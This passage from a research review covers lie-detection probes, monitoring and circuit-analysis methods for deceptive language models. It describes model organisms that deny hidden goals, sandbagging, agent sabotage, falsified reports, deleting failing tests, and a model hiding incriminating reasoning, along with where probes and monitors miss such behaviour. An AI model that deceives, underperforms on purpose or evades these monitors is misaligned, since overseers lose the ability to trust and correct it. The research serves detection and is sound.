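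A score below 0.5 seems to suggest that the model has hidden the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that faulty training examples can also produce it. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. Suppose the bit is 1. With an ally, the truth and the answer the model should give are both 1, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either. With a rival, the truth is still 1 but the answer is 0. A probe that has learned to read the answer will then rank every case backwards:

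AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the expected answer

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma model on this game until it lied to every rival. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 at recovering the truth from the last layer's activations, while one trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the truth, though the second probe may just have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu does not claim that this explains the low score on MASK, where the training examples were of a different kind.

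### Models that deny what they know

Cooney and colleagues wanted examples of lies where they had evidence of what the model believed. They trained 13 model organisms that reasoned openly about a hidden behaviour but denied it when asked. One believed the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating a sentence into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. This was better evidence of a lie than the denial alone, because the belief also affected a task that didn't mention gender.

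The table shows the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector reads | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the reply (Goldowsky-Dill's recipe) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
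| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained lies, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this method an advantage. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is partly circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. They conclude that current detectors may help an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

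Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model organism. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations labelled for knowing falsehoods, rather than trying to detect intent. In most of these, the conversation itself shows that the statement is false, for example because a tool has just returned the opposite result. To test a reply, they add a question after it, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compare the probe's scores when the model's next word is "Yes" and when it is "No".

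They tested the probes on eight models that deny a hidden goal. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them. The same denial could be a lie from one model and honest from another, so nobody could have distinguished them by the text alone. However, a much simpler measure, the model's own log-probability for admitting a lie minus its log-probability for denying it, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The follow-up question gives the diffuse behaviour a target token, and the simpler measure is in effect a logit difference. These researchers, too, kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, so the result may not extend to a model that never states its hidden goal there.

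On a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the probe scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model might not believe it had the hidden goal. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. Their explanation is reasonable, but if nobody can independently establish what the model believes, a low score could mean that the probe is bad or that the label is wrong.

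The probes also did well on agents whose instructions gave them a deceptive aim, which was to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. In one set of scenarios, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. The deceptive agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts. The probe must therefore have detected signs of falsification in the text rather than what Gemini believed.

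A probe for lying should also miss a harmful model that believes it is being honest, which *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) calls a fanatic. The paper's probes had a detection rate of 96 to 100% on a model trained to lie, but they measure whether a model believes it is honest.

### Inferring intent from a transcript

Many claims about strategic deception rest on transcripts in which a model does something wrong and then denies it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) compares these transcripts with the output of a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the machine says it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of its statements describe a trade and a cover-up, although no part of the machine selected the cover-up for its effect on anyone.

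Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that can turn such a transcript into a claim about intent:

- **Assuming an earlier decision.** He told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability.
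- **Assuming that the model preferred what it wrote.** Sampling sometimes picks an answer that the model scored lower. In questions about a factual record, where the sampling settings allowed a false answer at all, about one sampled answer in five was false.
- **Assuming that a preferred falsehood serves a purpose.** A model may prefer a false answer because it is wrong about the facts.
- **Assuming that the strategy was the model's own.** The prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

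Shkolnikov tested whether a falsehood serves a purpose in a version of the insider-trading scenario. The model plays a trading system that has acted on a secret tip, and someone asks whether it had non-public information. In one condition its manager, Amy, knows nothing about the source of the trade, and in the other she has already seen the message with the tip. Before sampling, he compared the model's preference for "Yes" and "No". The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't know about the tip.

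This gives researchers a contrast pair for deception. They could tell the coding agent either that the user has seen the test log or that he hasn't, and compare how often it reports success. But Shkolnikov's two prompts differ in more than what Amy knows. The second also repeats that the tip reached the model before it was public, which might prompt the model to answer "Yes" regardless of what Amy knows. The effect also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In Qwen, it was 25 points with positive wording and 1 point with negative wording. A follow-up on how to describe Amy's knowledge was inconclusive.

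Another experiment gave the models a motive to conceal, either alone or with instructions on how to do it. Adding the instructions raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so a motive alone was far from enough to produce the same behaviour in these models.

Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment establishes that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself. This standard may be too strict, since everything a model does comes from its training and its input. A developer deciding whether to trust a coding agent needs to know whether it will mislead her when that helps it finish the task. The source of the deception matters more for choosing a remedy. Whether a false report came from an unlikely sample also matters little to her if the agent takes thousands of samples a day.

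### Whether interpretability can find deception reliably

The case for looking inside models is that a deceptive model can easily say what its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He has since argued that this reasoning applies a lower standard to interpretability than to other methods. Because features reproduce a model's activations imperfectly, a search that finds no circuit for deception may have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. He expects neither internal nor external methods to be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people. He would combine them with other imperfect checks, such as reading a model's reasoning, setting traps for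 it, and checking whether many copies answer the same question consistently.

Some researchers accept this but still think internal evidence is essential. If a safe model and a dangerous one gave the same answers on every test, no study of those answers could tell them apart. Others doubt that written reasoning will remain readable, and GPT-6 Astra's tendency to put less incriminating information in its reasoning supports this doubt. Another argument is that developers train a public chatbot's words heavily to make it seem friendly but don't train its activations in the same way, so its internals might be more informative than its words, even if simply questioning a model organism works well.

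A more ambitious reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Nanda answers that the part they thought they understood could still carry unnoticed information, for example in the exact strength of each feature. He also said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

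The newer probes have not met that standard, but they can still be useful for monitoring. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps, ten of which are sabotage, and a probe catches 90% of sabotage with false alarms on 1% of other steps. It would flag nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 harmless steps. A second monitor could then check about 1,000 steps instead of all 100,000. The same probe could not be used to certify that an agent was honest, because it would miss one in ten acts of sabotage.

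Deception may also have no single mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare it to a tactic in chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of the way of another, without any component that represents this tactic. Deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behaviour, with a different cause each time.

Probes for knowing falsehoods avoid part of this problem, since they only need a consistent sign that the model is contradicting what it believes. They would miss a model that says whatever pleases the user without tracking whether it is true. They would also miss the agent that deletes the failing tests and truthfully reports that the rest pass, unless someone asks it a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The agent would then have to either admit the deletion or tell a lie that a probe could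 detect.

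## Checking that a proxy measures the behaviour

Researchers can ask an agent whether it did anything the user did not request, and score the answer. For other diffuse behaviours, they can score forced choices, passwords, articles or judges' verdicts. A study that uses one of these proxies has to show both that its circuit explains the proxy and that the proxy measures the behaviour, because there can be excellent evidence for the first claim even when the second is false.

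Suppose a researcher notices that flattering replies to business plans often begin with "What", as in "What a brilliant idea", and frank ones with "Before". She uses the logit of "What" minus the logit of "Before" as a proxy for flattery. She compares prompts where the plan is the user's with prompts where it is a stranger's, and finds six attention heads that, when patched, close 95% of the gap on new prompts. She then disables the heads and has the model write 200 full replies. Only 5% begin with "What", down from 70%, but readers call 61% of the replies flattering, compared with 63% before. The heads control how the model opens a reply but have little effect on whether it flatters, so a more accurate circuit for the opening word would not help her explain the flattery.

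### What a patching result can establish

Much of the evidence for circuits comes from patching one component at a time. If patching a head raises a logit difference by 0.5, researchers tend to reuse that number when they describe the rest of the circuit. This assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single patches generally cannot test this assumption.

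The reason is that single patches reach only some combinations of activations. Suppose head A feeds head B, and one number describes the output of each, a and b. Both are 0 on the original prompt, and B normally computes b = 2a. Patching A changes b too, so the experiment sees only cases where b = 2a. Patching B leaves a at 0. Now compare two possible rules for the score:

rule 1: score = a + b

rule 2: score = a + b + 5a(b − 2a)

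The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever b = 2a or a = 0, so the two rules agree when the researcher patches only a or only b. If the researcher sets a to 1 and b to 3 together, rule 1 gives 4 and rule 2 gives 9.

The more heads a score depends on, the more terms single patches can miss. If the score is a polynomial of degree three or less, two heads give it 10 coefficients. Single patches supply only 7 independent constraints on these, leaving 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. Five heads give 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These figures assume that each head responds linearly to earlier ones. If the connection is a softmax, no polynomial term is completely hidden from single patches.

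In real models, the problem was weak evidence. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, where each run used a pair of attention outputs. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the rules they considered. But in 171 runs, the mean square of the interaction they predicted from the connection was over ten times larger when they patched both outputs than when they patched one.

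They also propose a direct test, which needs four measurements:

interaction = score with both changed − score with only A changed − score with only B changed + score with neither changed

For the second measurement, the researcher has to hold B at its original output instead of letting it respond to A. In the example, rule 1 gives 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0 and rule 2 gives 9 − (−9) − 3 + 0 = 15. Any result other than zero means B's effect depends on A.

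Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the IOI circuit, with the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name as A and the name movers as B. In the median run, changing A altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, but the largest single change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise. The test sets the name mover's output by hand, so it does not show how A changes that output.

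Single patches could not have predicted this result. When the researchers fitted a polynomial to the single-patch data, its predictions of the interaction were off by 7.45 logits in the median run, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

Adding up separate effects therefore seems reasonable for these IOI heads, but this is little evidence that it works for heads involved in sycophancy. Chen and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they patched their opinion heads together and measured the combined effect. Their ranking of individual heads still depends on patching each one separately.

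Attribution patching adds an error of its own. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that flags doubtful estimates before anyone runs the real patch:

reliability score = size of the curvature correction / size of the estimate

If the estimate is 0.5 and the correction is −0.4, the score is 0.8 and the corrected effect is only 0.1. A score near zero suggests the estimate is safe to use. The correction must account for the whole network after the patched component. Using only the curvature of the patched neuron produced an error of more than 750%, worse than making no correction.

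### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Faithfulness tests replace everything outside a circuit, so the components inside it receive inputs they would not normally receive together. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this can make a worse circuit look better.

The researchers compared pairs of same-sized circuits for IOI and three other tasks in pretrained models. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new prompts, which for most tasks meant giving the intact model's answer more often. Among circuits from four automatic discovery methods, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, it did only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. These figures are for replacement values taken from other prompts. When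 the researchers used zeros instead, the worse circuit had the higher score in 37.6 to 44.1% of pairs, and the average gap in performance reached 11.75 points for one method.

Changing the formula did not solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, scores based on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all rated the worse circuit as better.

To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues took 100 of the misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's activations outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so a reversal may have been fairly easy to find, but each reversal also had to hold on new prompts.

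The two measures can disagree because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still get more top answers wrong. A researcher studying flattery wants to know what the model writes, so she should also compare her candidate circuits on the text they produce. In the backdoor study, Masiak and colleagues ranked units by log-probability and then counted actual replies before accepting a circuit.

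### One behaviour, several circuits

Researchers who search for a single circuit for a behaviour assume that the model produces the behaviour in the same way every time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that a circuit can score well even when it combines two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition problems scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. The circuit for entity binding scored only 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Someone who saw only this mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms, but it shared 15% of its connections only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both.

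Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. The researchers made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

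Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the start of a word sequence reappears and the model has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had noticeably different connections, but the connections found for one group also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the words were equally common.

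Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests separated these two mechanisms, but the study of word frequency could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside one component.

Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If the search selects any outgoing connection from a component, the shortcut keeps all of that component's outgoing connections, so the circuit being tested is larger than the one the search found.

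Comparing circuit diagrams is a poor way to count mechanisms. Researchers have to run each circuit on the other's examples, so they first need to divide the examples. In indirect object identification (IOI), they can sort sentences by the number of people or the order of the names. They may not know how to divide examples of sycophancy, because people call a reply sycophantic for the impression it makes, and the label covers a changed chemistry answer, an undeserved compliment and a missing warning. There is evidence that stated opinions and vague doubt act through largely different attention heads, and that the directions for agreement and praise are almost unrelated.

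If a dataset pools these cases, it could produce a circuit that scores well but has no single explanation. Pooling could also hide a mechanism that is rare in the data. For example, if 90% of the examples contain a stated opinion and 10% contain vague doubt, a circuit that scores 1 on the first kind and 0 on the second would still average 0.9.

One remedy is to group the examples before looking for a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* records how much each connection contributes on each example, then clusters examples with similar patterns. The clusters separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random splits. For sycophancy, the method might separate the most different mechanisms, but someone would still have to read the examples to learn what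 each cluster represents.

### Five checks on the proxy

Once a circuit explains the proxy measure, a researcher can test whether it also explains the behaviour. It makes sense to start with a control in which the output changes for some other reason, as in the label-swapped prompts for sycophancy, because this exposes heads that only retrieve answers. Such heads would pass several of the other checks, since they matter for new questions and new wordings and have more effect than random heads.

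For the secret-word prompts, the control could be a system prompt that tells the model to discuss only cooking. The model would still not give the word, even though nothing is secret. If suppressing the "secrecy" features also made the model give the word under this control prompt, the features would control whether the model answers the question, and calling them deception features would be misleading.

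The next check is whether the result transfers to new wordings and then to free text. A circuit that fails on new wordings may depend on the template, and one that works on new wordings but fails in free text may explain only the choice of a letter or an opening word. When a result doesn't transfer, it helps to find out which part of the method failed. When Tan and colleagues moved their sandbagging edit to a second set of science questions, three runs that had succeeded fell below the threshold of recovering 70% of the lost accuracy, one of them by less than half a percentage point. In all three, editing a different layer recovered at least 84%, so the axis still worked in these models and only the choice of layer had failed to transfer.

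Comparing the chosen group of components with random groups shows whether disturbing the model in any way could produce the effect. With 99 random groups, the chosen group would rank first by chance about once in 100 tries.

The random components should resemble the chosen ones in other respects, including how active they are and where they are in the network. Kadu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would have been hard to interpret even with less noise, because the control heads were in layers 0 to 3 and the IOI heads were in layers 7 and 8.

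Researchers also need to measure unrelated abilities, because an intervention can reduce flattery by making the model worse at writing or less responsive to anything the user says. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts that stated no opinion, but they used questions they had selected because the model answered them correctly. Their results show that the model could still retrieve those answers. A broader test would include tasks such as summarising a document or changing the format when asked.

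The most demanding check is to predict behaviour that wasn't used to find the circuit. The researcher with the business plans could record the activity of the heads in her circuit on 400 new prompts, before the model replies, and predict which replies readers will call flattering. Suppose readers then call 70% of replies flattering in the quarter with the highest activity and 20% in the quarter with the lowest. That would be good evidence that the heads track flattery in ordinary use. If both rates were 45%, intervening on the heads might still change the behaviour, but something else would determine when it normally occurs.

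The table shows which of these checks each main study included, whatever the result. The studies are Chen and colleagues on sycophancy, Tan and colleagues on sandbagging, Hanna and Ameisen on planning, and Lim and colleagues on deception. The table leaves out related work, such as Le and colleagues' tests of sandbagging in code and longer text. Planning has the fullest set of checks, perhaps because choosing "an" to suit a later noun is so close to the definition of planning.

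| Check | Sycophancy | Sandbagging | Planning | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control that changes the output for another reason | Done: swapped labels | Missing: no honest request for a wrong answer | Partly done: ruled out a purely direct push towards "an" | Missing |
| New wordings and free text | Partly done: several wordings and short answers, scored on the first token | Partly done: new questions and an unseen evaluation notice, scored on the answer letter | Done: other grammar tasks, couplets and stories, with weaker results | Missing: same 100 prompts for finding and testing features |
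| Random components | Partly done: patched every head separately, but ablated no random groups | Missing | Done: random active features | Partly done: random groups came from the same list of secrecy features |
| Unrelated abilities | Partly done: accuracy on the same questions without an opinion | Missing | Partly done: little effect on cases that call for "a" | Missing |
| Prediction of behaviour not used to find the circuit | Missing | Partly done: predicted which layer to edit, but not when a model would sandbag | Partly done: mid-sized models had fewer active planning features when they chose the wrong article | Missing |
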